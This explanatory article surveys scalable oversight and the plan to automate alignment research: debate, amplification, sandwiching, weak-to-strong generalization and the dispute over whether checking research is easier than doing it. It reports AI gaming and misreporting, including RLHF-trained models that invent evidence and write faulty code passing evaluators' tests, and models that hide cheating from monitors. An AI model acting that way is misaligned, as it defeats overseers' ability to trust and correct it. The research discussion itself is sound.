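# Scalable oversight as a prerequisite for automating alignment research

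## What are scalable oversight and automated alignment research?

Scalable oversight is the study of how people can reliably supervise AI work that they cannot judge well unaided. Automated alignment research uses AI systems to propose, run, interpret or judge research on getting AI systems to do what people intend. Several AI laboratories and research institutes plan to have AI systems do much of the work of aligning more capable successors. Scalable oversight became part of the plan because somebody would have to tell good AI-written research from bad.

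Alignment is easiest to define by contrast with capability. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) calls a language model capable of a task if a modest intervention, such as some further training on good examples, would get it to perform well. It calls the model misaligned if it is capable but still performs badly when simply asked to do the task. In the paper's example, a model trained on the internet has absorbed more medical research than any one clinician, but also much debunked research and many uninformed social media posts, and nothing guarantees that it will draw on the sound research when a patient asks a question. A worse kind of misalignment is scheming, in which an AI strategically pursues a hidden objective. But supervision can fail even without scheming if a model has learned to please its supervisors.

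### Training on human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is one of the main tools for aligning language models. Developers collect people's ratings of a model's outputs. They then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings, because having people rate every output would cost too much. They use these predictions to adjust the original model so that its outputs get high predicted ratings. RLHF therefore uses predicted human ratings as a proxy for correctness.

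Training a model on human ratings works well while raters can tell good behaviour from bad. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of where it would stop working, in which an assistant writes a million lines of extremely complicated code and a person has to judge whether the code follows the user's intentions and is safe to run. The person will still produce a rating, but training will push the model towards code that looks right to them, whether or not it is.

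In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this effect on two tasks with known answers. They trained one small model to answer questions about a long passage and another to write programs, using rewards that imitated human raters' judgements. The programming model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests available, because raters in a pilot study had mostly relied on a couple of simple tests of their own. Evaluators then judged outputs from before and after training, with three minutes for each question and ten for each program. Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the set-up, but correctness barely changed. When a model was wrong both before and after training, evaluators became about 24 points more likely to accept the wrong answer on the reading task and 18 points more likely on the programming task. After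 training, the question-answering model cherry-picked or invented evidence, and the programming model wrote faulty code that passed the evaluators' tests and was harder to read.

The models were small and the evaluators had a three-minute limit, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current systems. But the mechanism requires only a gap between what is right and what raters can recognize as right, and a hard enough task creates that gap for every rater, even without a time limit.

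### Scalable oversight

The term "scalable oversight" goes back at least to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which used it for the problem of training a system whose behaviour people can check only occasionally. The paper's example is an office-cleaning robot that should throw away stray candy wrappers but set aside stray cellphones. The robot can ask people whether they have lost anything, but not very often, so it has to learn the right behaviour from a limited number of checks. By 2022 the emphasis had shifted, and Bowman and colleagues described the problem as supervising systems that may be better than their supervisors at most of the skills a task requires.

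A supervisor may lack time or understanding, and people disagree about which shortage matters more. A forum post, *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, argues that the shortage of time matters more, because people could understand any single AI action if they investigated it for long enough, but they don't have time to do this for every action. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, likewise expect the volume of AI output to threaten human oversight long before experts become unable to understand it. The shortage of time does seem likely to come first, but the shortage of understanding would remain a problem, and a tool that only speeds up checking would not solve it.

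Most of the proposed methods use AI to help with supervision. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced debate, in which two AI systems argue opposing sides before a judge who knows less than they do. For example, one system recommends Alaska for a holiday and the other recommends Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, the second replies that an expedited one takes two weeks, and the judge only has to settle that last point. In critique, a model points out flaws in another model's output, on the theory that a person can confirm a flaw more easily than find it. Task decomposition breaks a question that is too big for people to judge into smaller ones that they can judge, then uses the answers to support an answer to the original question.

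In weak-to-strong supervision, researchers train a stronger model on labels from a weaker one, as a stand-in for people supervising AI more capable than themselves, and test whether the stronger model avoids repeating the weaker one's mistakes. Burns and colleagues distinguish this from scalable oversight because it relies on the stronger model to generalize beyond poor supervision rather than improving the supervision. Other researchers treat the two as parts of one subject.

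It is not obvious how to test an oversight method meant for work that people cannot grade. Bowman and colleagues adopted a proposal from the researcher Ajeya Cotra called sandwiching. Experimenters choose a task on which a model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The ordinary people work with the model, and the experts take part only at the end, to grade the result. In a first trial, participants used an unreliable chat assistant to help answer specialist exam questions and questions about stories they had no time to read in full. They scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. The trial had only four people per task, after the researchers excluded one unusually strong participant from each group, and it used answer keys instead of experts.

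Sandwiching also requires someone who can judge the task. Jan Leike, who has worked on alignment at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, pointed out in a talk that at some point there will be no better-qualified people left to hire (Leike (2024), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Scalable oversight protocols of this sort have been tested in experiments, but as of October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues reported no documented case of a leading laboratory using them in production.

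### The parts of alignment research

Whether people can supervise automated alignment research depends on the kind of task. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) uses Leike's spectrum of research tasks, which runs from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has clear criteria for success, on which experts reliably agree. A fuzzy task has no such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about whether someone has done it well.

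Some fuzzy tasks are easy to check. Almost anyone can say whether a photograph contains a bus, though few people could write down the rule they use. Hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks are those on which human judgement is systematically wrong. A laboratory can average the answers of more reviewers to reduce errors that go in different directions, but if the reviewers all err in the same direction, adding more of them only makes the laboratory more confident in a wrong answer.

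Suppose a team wants to know whether a model is honest about its own mistakes. Somebody first has to choose that question over others, which is a fuzzy task. Bowkis and colleagues count steering a body of research, which includes deciding what is worth pursuing and whether the research as a whole is broad enough, among the important tasks that are hard to supervise. Designing the experiment is also fuzzy, though less so. A reviewer can check that the design includes a proper comparison, but must judge whether the experiment would reveal dishonesty rather than mere forgetfulness.

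Writing the code is close to the crisp end, since it either implements the design or does not, and running it is crisper still. Interpreting the results falls nearer the middle. Any competent colleague can check the statistics, but it is harder to tell whether a fall in false answers means that the model has become more honest or that it has recognized that it is being tested.

The last step is judging what the results imply for safety, which is the fuzziest part and the one that matters most. Capabilities researchers can train a model, score it on a benchmark, change something and try again, but alignment researchers cannot safely give a powerful AI the opportunity to do serious harm and watch what it does. They have to study substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and then decide how much they can infer about the AI they are worried about. Some alignment research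 involves no experiments. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, calls this conceptual research, which people have to evaluate by thinking it through because they can't rely on experiments or formal proofs.

Automation has advanced furthest on crisp tasks. Leike (2026) reports in *Alignment is not solved* that by January 2026 Anthropic's model Claude was writing almost all of the company's research code, running standard procedures such as evaluations mostly by itself, and doing most of the reading of test transcripts. He expected research taste, the sense of which ideas deserve the effort, to be harder to automate, but added that decisions of taste take up only a very small fraction of his colleagues' time. This is a reason to expect that automating the rest would save a lot of time, though the time a decision takes is a poor guide to how much depends on it. Anthropic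 has since estimated that Claude led 26% of its research and development in August 2026, where leading means completing most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises and approves. Bodkin and colleagues cite this figure, which covers much more than alignment.

Crisp and fuzzy tasks are also harder to separate than a list of them suggests. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of automated red teaming, in which one AI searches for ways to make another misbehave. The task looks crisp because each attempt either produces the bad behaviour or doesn't, but the searching AI also has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment, how to interpret ambiguous episodes and how to present its findings. People who delegate only crisp tasks to AI therefore still delegate many small judgements.

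### The alignment MVP

A natural milestone for automated alignment research is the alignment MVP. MVP stands for minimum viable product, a business term for the simplest version of a product that is good enough to use. *A minimal viable product for alignment* (Leike, 2022) describes an alignment MVP as an AI system aligned well enough to speed up research on aligning more capable systems. Carlsmith's standard is more definite and is the one to keep in mind. It requires an alignment MVP to safely do alignment research at least as well as top human experts.

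Such a system would not have to be smarter than the best researchers, because it could work faster and try many more things at once. Leike also did not require it to be fully aligned. It could leave out some of the information it had, as long as it was sometimes helpful. This fits his looser definition better than Carlsmith's stricter one, because an assistant that helps occasionally can speed up a field without being able to do the field's research on its own.

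Building an alignment MVP is different from handing alignment research over to AI. Carlsmith uses "hand-off" to mean the point at which people no longer play any meaningful role in ensuring the safety or quality of the research. An alignment MVP might still depend on human supervision, and in principle a system well beyond the human level might too. This supervision would not have to delay the research, which could continue on its own while people evaluated the work as it appeared and stepped in only when they found a problem.

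Much depends on what counts as "meaningful". A person who supervises and approves work that Claude leads has a role on paper, but Bodkin and colleagues observe that Anthropic's definition does not require that person to understand the work, and they regard approval without understanding as meaningless. If they are right, a laboratory could reach hand-off without deciding to, by letting its reviewers fall behind.

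### Performance gap recovered

For a few alignment problems, a number can do much of the reviewer's work. The best-known such number is performance gap recovered (PGR), which Burns and colleagues defined for weak-to-strong supervision. It compares three models on the same test. The weak teacher is a small model. The student is a stronger model that has learned from the teacher's labels, errors included. The fully supervised student is the same strong model trained on the true answers, and it serves as a ceiling. Then:

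PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (fully supervised student − weak teacher)

Suppose the teacher scores 60% on the test and the ceiling is 80%, a gap of 20 points. A student that scores 64.6% has recovered 4.6 of those points, for a PGR of 4.6 / 20 = 0.23. A student that scores 79.4% has recovered 19.4 of them, for a PGR of 0.97. A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it did as well as if it had learned from the true answers. Because PGR is a ratio, it does not show the size of the gap. If the teacher scored 78% and the ceiling were the same, a PGR of 0.97 would be a gain of less than two points.

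The accuracies in this example are invented, but the two scores are real and come from *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026). Two human researchers spent a week tuning existing methods and reached a best score of 0.23. A team of nine automated alignment researchers reached 0.97 within five days. An automated alignment researcher (AAR) is an AI agent that does alignment research with little human direction. These AARs proposed ideas, ran experiments, analysed the results and shared their findings with one another.

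The comparison was possible because the problem is outcome-gradable, meaning a computer can score the result. The true answers were already known, and the experimenters kept them from the agents. Wen and colleagues note that most alignment research today is not outcome-gradable. There is no answer key for whether an honesty test measured honesty, or whether the question was worth asking. If people cannot tell good AI-written alignment research from bad, what would let them rely on it?

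## How did oversight research become part of the plan to automate alignment?

In 2018, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published three proposals for supervising AI on tasks that people cannot judge directly. The researchers wanted to train capable AI systems of every kind, and scientific research was only one of the intended tasks. OpenAI gave these methods a narrower purpose in 2022, when it set out to build an AI that could do alignment research. A year later, it created a team to carry out the plan.

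### Debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling

Irving and colleagues began with the fact that some tasks are harder to supervise than others. People can sort images into categories, so an AI can learn to do this by imitating them. Most people cannot make a robot do a backflip, but they can tell whether it has done one, so an AI can learn from their ratings. On harder tasks, an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for a rater to notice. A second AI could point out the flaw, but its criticism might also contain a flaw, which someone would then have to point out. In a debate, the two AIs continue this exchange until the human judge can settle whatever is still in dispute.

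Debaters in training earn a reward only for winning, so the method works only if lying is harder than refuting a lie. Otherwise, training would favour the better liar. Irving and colleagues treated this as a hypothesis to test, but they showed that it holds for some mathematical problems. Suppose one debater, Alice, states how many prime numbers there are below a million. The judge cannot count them, but can ask Alice for the count in each half of the range and check that the two add up to her total. If the total is wrong, at least one of the halves is wrong too, and her opponent Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in two, and so on. After about twenty rounds they are arguing about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

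In this example, a judge who can only add and test one number catches an error in a count over a million numbers. Irving and colleagues proved a general version of this result. If the debaters play perfectly, a judge limited to fairly quick computations can get correct answers to any problem in PSPACE, a very large class that includes perfect play in many board games. They offered the theorem as an analogy, because human judges are not algorithms and most questions do not split as neatly as a count of primes. In their one experiment, the judge was a simple program that identified handwritten digits from only six pixels of each image. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when debaters chose which pixels to reveal.

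In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed iterated amplification, a method for training AI on tasks "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy, securing a large computer network or advancing the scientific frontier. No single person can do these tasks, or judge an AI's attempt at them except perhaps by waiting years for the results. In iterated amplification, a person answers a hard question by splitting it into subquestions, giving these to several copies of an AI and combining the replies. The AI then learns to produce the combined answer in one step. At first the copies are useless, and the AI learns only what the person could have answered alone. But this makes the copies slightly more useful, so the person can answer slightly harder questions, which the AI then learns to answer too. If all goes well, the finished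 AI approximates the work of an enormous team of people.

Christiano and colleagues tried this on five small computational problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. The AI learned them almost as quickly as it did when trained on the correct answers. A hand-written program split up the questions instead of a person, so the researchers acknowledged that the experiments gave no evidence on whether people can split up realistic problems.

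*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) came closest to the later plan. It proposed recursive reward modelling, which builds on the reward models used in RLHF. People train an AI on a task they can judge, use it to help them judge another AI's work on a harder task, and repeat. In one example, an AI runs experiments and writes a research paper, and another AI helps a person review it by checking whether the experiments were sound and whether the paper is clear, new and faithful to the results. Leike and colleagues thought this was feasible because research is often much easier to assess than to do, and peer reviewers assess it routinely.

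The same paper describes two ways the method could fail. If the reviewers overlook some aspect of the work, nothing in training stops the next AI from getting that aspect badly wrong. Mistakes could also accumulate, with a small error in one AI leading to a larger one in the AI it helps to train. Leike and colleagues left open whether anyone could prevent this. The problem is worse if the paper under review is about alignment, because a mistake the reviewers miss can affect both how people train the next AI and how they judge it.

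### The turn in 2022

Leike and colleagues had called their goal a "minimal viable product", meaning a method of alignment that was good enough in practice. By 2022 Leike had moved from DeepMind to OpenAI and was using the phrase for an AI that does alignment research. He argued that people might not be able to solve alignment completely on their own, but might still be able to build an AI that could help them do it. Another of his reasons for automating the research was that the field had more promising projects than people to pursue them. If AI could do the research, a laboratory could get more of it done by buying more computing power.

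OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), which Leike wrote with John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu, turned this idea into a company plan. OpenAI would train AI systems with human feedback, train them to help people evaluate AI, and train them to do alignment research. The 2018 proposals had been about the second of these, which was now a step towards the third. Human researchers would spend more and more of their time reviewing AI-written research, until AI did almost all of the intellectual work.

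Oversight would therefore provide the ratings for training the AI researcher and help people judge the research it produced. Using the same method for both saves work, but a blind spot in the AI assistance could then affect both the ratings and the judgments. OpenAI listed a version of this problem among the plan's limitations, warning that AI assistance might amplify subtle biases or vulnerabilities in the assistant.

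The evidence that AI could help with evaluation was encouraging but narrow. On a summarization task, people found 50% more flaws on average when they were given an AI's critical comments. But reviewers can check a summary against the original text, and they have no similar reference for judging whether the results of an experiment on a weak model apply to a stronger one.

OpenAI also admitted that the least capable AI that could help with alignment research might already be too dangerous to use without proper alignment. People would then have to solve much of the problem before AI could help. OpenAI hoped to avoid this because the AI would need human-level ability only in the relevant fields, and because language models did not, by default, act as independent agents with their own goals. The second reason is less reassuring now, since the AARs of 2026 were agents. Leike accepted the further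 risk that an AI able to do alignment research would probably speed up AI development in general, because the daily work is so similar. He expected AI to automate that work anyway.

### Testing whether AI help improves supervision

The plan depended on people being able to supervise AI with AI help. In November 2022, Bowman and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, published their sandwiching experiment as a way to measure progress on this. In the full design, non-experts work with a model and experts grade the result. If the experts find too many mistakes, the researchers change the oversight method and try again. The researchers want a method so reliable that the non-experts succeed on the first attempt and can tell that they have.

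In the first trial, all questions were multiple-choice, and participants had five minutes for each question about a story of roughly 5,000 words. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Assistant alone, best result | 66% | 67% |
| People with the assistant | 75% | 77% |
| People with the assistant, answers pooled | 78% | 86% |
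| Experts, or readers with no time limit (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

With the assistant's help, participants on average closed more than half of the gap to the experts, partly by cross-examining the assistant. On the exam questions, for example, they asked about each possible answer separately and restarted the conversation in between, so that the assistant's earlier replies could not influence its later ones.

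A supervisor also has to know when an answer is reliable, and the results on this were worse. Pooled answers with 99% confidence, the highest the scoring allowed, were correct only 81% of the time on exam questions and 88% on story questions. Participants sometimes accepted false claims because the assistant sounded sure of them. The experimenters also showed participants the correct answer after every question, which let them find out which ways of questioning the assistant worked. Supervisors of new research would not have those answers.

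### Superalignment

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to carry out its plan, with a budget and a four-year deadline. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced that Leike and Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, would lead the team, which aimed to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. The team would first build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up the work and align increasingly capable systems.

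OpenAI promised the project 20% of the computing power it had secured to date. The amount was fixed and spread over four years, so its share of OpenAI's total would shrink as the company acquired more.

The technical plan was mostly about making the first automated researcher trustworthy. The team would train it using scalable oversight, because OpenAI did not expect RLHF to work on AI much smarter than people. Some tasks would still be too hard for people to supervise, even with assistance, so the team also planned to study generalization, or how training on tasks that people can supervise affects a model's behaviour on tasks that they can't.

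The team would then validate the model by automating the search for bad behaviour and for signs of problems in its internal workings. Finally, it would stress test the whole process by deliberately training misaligned models and checking that its methods caught the worst of them. Without such a test, researchers who found no problems could not tell whether the model was safe or their search had missed something. A stress test can help them tell, but only for kinds of misalignment they know how to create.

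OpenAI added that solving the problem would include producing evidence and arguments that convinced other machine learning and safety researchers. An automated researcher might write those arguments, but people outside the company would still have to be able to assess them. Leike told the 80,000 Hours podcast that the approach was "pretty likely going to work", partly because he believed that evaluating alignment research is easier than producing it.

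### The first weak-to-strong experiments

In December 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI published the Superalignment team's work on generalization. They explained in an appendix that weak-to-strong supervision was meant to help align the first model capable of automating alignment research. They expected that model to exceed human ability in important ways, so its human supervisors would be like weak teachers with a strong student.

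Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest trained with about ten million times as much compute as the smallest. Each teacher was a smaller model that they first trained on correct answers. They hoped the student already had the relevant knowledge from its original training, so the teacher's labels only had to show it which task to do.

The researchers tried this on 22 language classification tasks, on chess puzzles and on the data that OpenAI used to train reward models for ChatGPT. On the language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the performance gap. With the smallest teacher, they recovered only about 25%, but this rose to nearly 80% when the researchers rewarded them during training for confidence in their own answers, even where these contradicted the teacher.

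On chess, students recovered more than 40% of the gap when the teacher was not much smaller, but almost none when the teacher was tiny. Burns and colleagues therefore tried a chain of models, each teaching a somewhat larger one. This resembles the plan to automate alignment, in which people align one AI and use it to help align the next. The chain improved results on chess, but helped only slightly on the language tasks and not at all on reward modelling.

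Reward modelling was the weakest setting overall. Students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. An extra round of training on the conversations, without the human preferences, added roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. This result matters more than the good ones because reward modelling was the closest of the three tasks to what the plan required. A reward model that copies a weak supervisor's mistakes will pass them on to every model trained on its scores.

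Even the good results may have been too optimistic, because the students in these experiments found their teachers' mistakes hard to imitate. Future models may be very good at predicting human mistakes, having learned from so much human writing. To test an extreme case, Burns and colleagues wrote the teacher's answer into every question, so the student could copy it. The average PGR on the language tasks fell from around 0.2 to almost zero. When they rewarded confidence, it fell from around 0.8 to 0.05.

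Another test replaced the teacher's mistakes with the same number of random ones. The student did much better because it could not predict random mistakes and so did not learn them. This is a problem for fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise, because human errors on them follow a pattern that a capable model could learn. The supervisor is also very important in later theoretical work. According to *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), the student is limited mainly by the teacher's quality and the training objective, and too much training makes the student fit the teacher's errors.

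Burns and colleagues also listed the assumptions behind their alignment plan. They expected newly pretrained models to have no long-term goals and so not to deceive their trainers. They also assumed that the first models able to automate alignment research would be only moderately superhuman, and that people would have enough time to use them before superintelligence arrived. They did not claim that these assumptions were true, and they called for work to test them or make them true.

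### The end of the team

Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company dissolved the Superalignment team less than a year into its four-year programme. Leike moved to Anthropic, where he became a co-lead of the Alignment Science team and kept the same goal. He describes his team as studying how to align an automated alignment researcher, with work on scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalization and resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training.

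## Is checking alignment research easier than doing it?

Leike's plan for automating alignment research depends on people being able to judge the research with much less effort than it takes to produce. If judging took as much time and skill as producing, an AI that wrote a thousand studies would save people very little work. Leike believes that evaluation is easier than generation for many tasks, including alignment research. Eliezer Yudkowsky and John Wentworth disagree, and expect people to approve bad alignment research without noticing its flaws.

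Suppose an AI agent writes a study on detecting dishonesty with a probe, a small program trained to read some property off a language model's internal activity. The agent collects honest answers and lies from a model, trains the probe to tell them apart, and reports that the probe is right 98% of the time on new questions. The agent concludes that the laboratory can use the probe to catch its next model lying. A reviewer has to decide whether to believe this.

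### The case that checking is easier

*Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) contains Leike's fullest case that checking work is easier than doing it. He points out that spectators can tell who is winning a football match they could never play in, and shoppers can compare smartphones they could not build. Employers also spend far less time assessing their staff than the staff spend working. Research is notoriously hard to assess, but Leike argues that reviewers still do much better than chance. He estimates that writing a paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, takes more than 1,000 hours, while four reviewers spending three hours each would take 12 hours in total. Yet when two committees reviewed the same papers, they agreed 77% of the time on whether to accept them.

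Chance alone could produce much of the 77% agreement. NeurIPS accepts roughly a quarter of submissions, and two committees that each accepted a quarter at random would agree on 62.5% of papers (0.25² + 0.75²). Committees can also agree and both be wrong. For example, two reviewers who assume that a model lying on instruction looks the same internally as a model lying for its own reasons will both accept the probe study.

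Leike, in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, expects critiques from other models to help people check research, since confirming a bug is easier than finding it. For example, every lie in the probe study might have come from a prompt containing the word "lie", while none of the honest answers did. The probe may then have learned only to detect that word. A reviewer who had not thought of this could confirm it in minutes after reading about it in an AI's critique.

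Easily verified results also help with training, because a developer can reward an AI for producing them. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei considers this one of the most important ideas in AI now that reinforcement learning works well.

Leike adds that if alignment research were no easier to judge than to do, a human researcher who solved the alignment problem could not convince anyone else, and every developer would have to solve it again. But people who judge a colleague's work usually also know something about the colleague. Carlsmith compares this to checking an employee's code. The employer's checks may catch honest mistakes but miss bugs the employee has hidden, and this is good enough if the employer has reason to trust the employee. Reviewers may have less reason to trust an AI, so they may have to learn more from the research itself. They can make up for some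 of the missing trust by testing the AI in an enormous range of situations, which no psychologist can do with a person.

### Wentworth's objection

Computer science has a precise version of Leike's principle. NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and P is the class of problems it can solve quickly. Most computer scientists believe that the two classes differ, which would mean that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but not quick to find. Leike cites this belief to support his view. Wentworth, an alignment researcher, replies in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that NP includes only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so it doesn't show whether checking is easier than solving for other problems.

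His counterexample is the halting problem. Anyone can write a program that halts, such as one that prints a word and stops, but no algorithm can determine, for every possible program, whether it halts. Commenters on the post objected that nobody has to accept every program. A customer who wants a program that halts can reject any that doesn't obviously do so, and a laboratory could likewise return the probe study until the agent makes it simple enough to check.

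This policy helps with studies that reviewers know they can't judge, but not with studies that look obviously right and are wrong. Wentworth is most worried about cases where somebody is trying to produce such a study. The reviewer then has to rule out every possible flaw, because the other side needs only one that goes unnoticed. He argues that reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because nobody expects reviewers to catch everything. He suggests that almost nobody would feel competent to review if missing a flaw carried a death sentence.

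One commenter replied that nobody would feel competent to write papers either, and that delegating work to AI requires only a meaningful chance of catching bad work. That may be true in training, where a large enough penalty can discourage an AI from cheating even if people rarely catch it. But the laboratory also has to decide whether to rely on the probe when it deploys its next model, and a meaningful chance of having spotted a fatal flaw is a weak reason to rely on it.

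The commenter and Wentworth also disagreed about how easily people recognize flaws once someone has pointed them out. The commenter asked for examples of software vulnerabilities that people struggle to recognize even after an explanation. Some entries from the Underhanded C contest, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, were fairly easy for laypeople to recognize. Wentworth cited jury trials as indirect evidence for his view, since juries are unreliable even though lawyers point out the flaws in each other's cases. Another commenter noted that juries can go wrong for other reasons, such as unclear instructions from the court.

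The contest entries are the better evidence, because people can run the code and settle who is right. They support Leike's hope that AI critics will make review easier. But confirming one flaw does not rule out others. The reviewer of the probe study can have the agent remove the word "lie" from every prompt and still not know whether the probe relies on another shortcut.

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth applies his argument to alignment research. He expects that if he closely researched anything he has bought for his house, such as his keyboard, carpet or refrigerator, he would usually find a fault that makes his life worse and would have been worth paying to fix. Manufacturers have little reason to fix faults that buyers don't notice. He expects AI-written alignment research to be bad in the same way, because the people who commission it don't know what to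 look for.

Leike also cites consumer products as evidence, but one of his examples better supports Wentworth's position. Nutritional supplements often lack the ingredients on their labels, because buyers would need laboratory equipment to check. Shoppers seem good at comparing qualities they know about and can observe. A commenter on Wentworth's post pointed out that a flawed product can still be worth buying, as most refrigerators are. But a probe that misses one kind of lie may be worse than no probe if it leads an AI lab to trust a model that tells such lies.

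### Yudkowsky and Christiano

Yudkowsky, who worked on alignment at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes a broader objection in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He argues that people cannot tell from inspecting an AI's output whether its effects in the real world will be good. In his view, an AI able to save the world from other dangerous AI would have to make plans that depend on things people do not know. People could foresee everything a plan would do only if the AI were much weaker than they are in the plan's field. He also expects an AI trained on human ratings to learn the raters' systematic errors.

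Paul Christiano, who helped invent debate and iterated amplification, disagrees in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He calls the claim that people could not verify AI contributions to alignment research "probably wrong and clearly overconfident", because it does not match practical experience of research and development, where he writes that "verification is much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". He gives no examples, and most of the experience he appeals to involves people checking other people's work.

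The two are partly talking about different AIs. Yudkowsky means a system smarter than people in whatever field it works in, whereas an alignment MVP only has to match the best human researchers. If a good colleague could write up the probe study so that a reviewer could follow it, an AI of similar ability should be able to do the same. But Yudkowsky's objection becomes stronger as the AI improves, and the plan is to use each AI to help align a more capable one.

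Yudkowsky also cites his dispute with Christiano as evidence. In a remark that Carlsmith quotes, he says that people in the effective altruism movement had spent ten years arguing about which of the two to believe. By his account, both men were honest and people still could not work out who was right, so he does not see how they would judge the arguments of an AI that might be lying. This is a good reason to doubt that people can settle broad arguments about alignment by listening to both sides, but a weaker reason to doubt that they can check the probe study, because they can repeat its experiments.

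### Three kinds of research

Carlsmith distinguishes research that people can test from research they can only argue about. He sorts research into three kinds by how people judge it.

In the first kind, which he calls "number go up", people mainly ask whether some measurement improved. Capabilities research has many such measurements. Alignment research has some too, including the rate at which a model cheats on its tasks, the probe's accuracy on a fixed set of lies, and PGR. If the agent reports raising the probe's accuracy from 90% to 98%, a reviewer can run the probe to check. Carlsmith considers this the easiest kind of research to evaluate, although someone still has to decide whether the number is worth raising.

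The second kind is normal science, such as physics and biology, where people ask whether an experiment was well designed, which explanation fits the data and what to test next. One of his alignment examples is an experiment by Baker and colleagues (2025), who trained a model not to express bad intentions in its written reasoning and found that this hid the model's cheating without stopping it. A reviewer of the probe study would be doing normal science by asking whether the probe responds to lying or only to the prompts' wording, and then testing it on lies the model told in other circumstances.

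Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating normal science, because people have a good record of judging it. He credits this to experiments, which let researchers test their ideas repeatedly, and to formal methods such as mathematical proof. Experiments are unusually easy to run in alignment research, since researchers can inspect and alter a model's internals and repeat tests at computer speed. Neuroscientists have much less access to the brain. Companies will also want to automate biology and other sciences, which gives them a commercial reason to get better at checking AI-written research. Carlsmith warns that this may happen too late to help with alignment, and that mistakes in other fields may be less harmful. If an attempt to train a more capable model fails, for example, the developer loses time and money but can try again.

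The third kind is conceptual research. Carlsmith's examples include the original proposals for debate and iterated amplification, as well as work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Einstein's theory of relativity involved deep new concepts, but it does not count as conceptual research in this sense because it made predictions that people could test. Research can also move out of the category, as debate did when models became good enough to try it.

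One conceptual question about the probe is whether a far more capable model could learn to lie without producing the internal activity that the probe detects. Testing current models can't settle this. Carlsmith is least optimistic about evaluating conceptual research, because people disagree persistently in philosophy, politics and forecasts of the distant future. Philosophers often agree on which work is good even when they disagree about the answers, but he thinks they still disagree enough to justify pessimism. He hopes that automated experiments can improve the methods for checking conceptual work.

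The probe study involves all three kinds of research. A reviewer can confirm the 98% figure, repeat the experiments and find the analysis sound, but still have no good way to check the claim the laboratory would act on, which is that the probe will work on the next model.

### When the decisive test is unsafe

The most direct test of the probe would be to give a highly capable, dishonest model a real chance to gain power by lying, and see whether the probe catches it. If the probe failed, the laboratory might not be able to try again. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note by Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute for the institute's alignment team, argues that this puts alignment research at a disadvantage. They credit the point to Charlie Griffin.

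The note describes a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. Giving a new drug to patients shows whether it works but may kill them, while testing it in a petri dish is safe but may not predict its effect on people. The trade-off is mild for an AI meant to make money. A developer could train it to increase the value of a virtual trading account, a real one or a whole company. Each measure is more direct than the one before and carries more financial and legal risk, but the developer could probably make several attempts even with a whole company. Direct feedback also helps with vague questions. People may struggle to judge whether an idea for improving capabilities is good, but if it is, benchmark scores eventually go up.

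Capabilities researchers can safely wait for results, though the AI they produce may be unsafe. Alignment researchers cannot safely wait. They can reward an AI for research that looks good to human reviewers, but according to the note, this may also be unwise. The note concludes that automated alignment research could fail to keep up with automated capabilities research even if the alignment problem is solvable in principle.

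Researchers can still learn a lot from safe tests. Christiano accepts that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but he rejects the claim that they can learn nothing from experiments and failures before then. He thinks Yudkowsky often confuses the two claims. Carlsmith makes a similar point with the example of a man called Bob. Carlsmith can know enough about Bob to be confident, before handing him a butcher's knife, that Bob will not stab him with it. Researchers could test the probe by training a weaker model to pursue a hidden goal and lie about it, and then checking whether the probe catches lies unlike those the probe was trained on.

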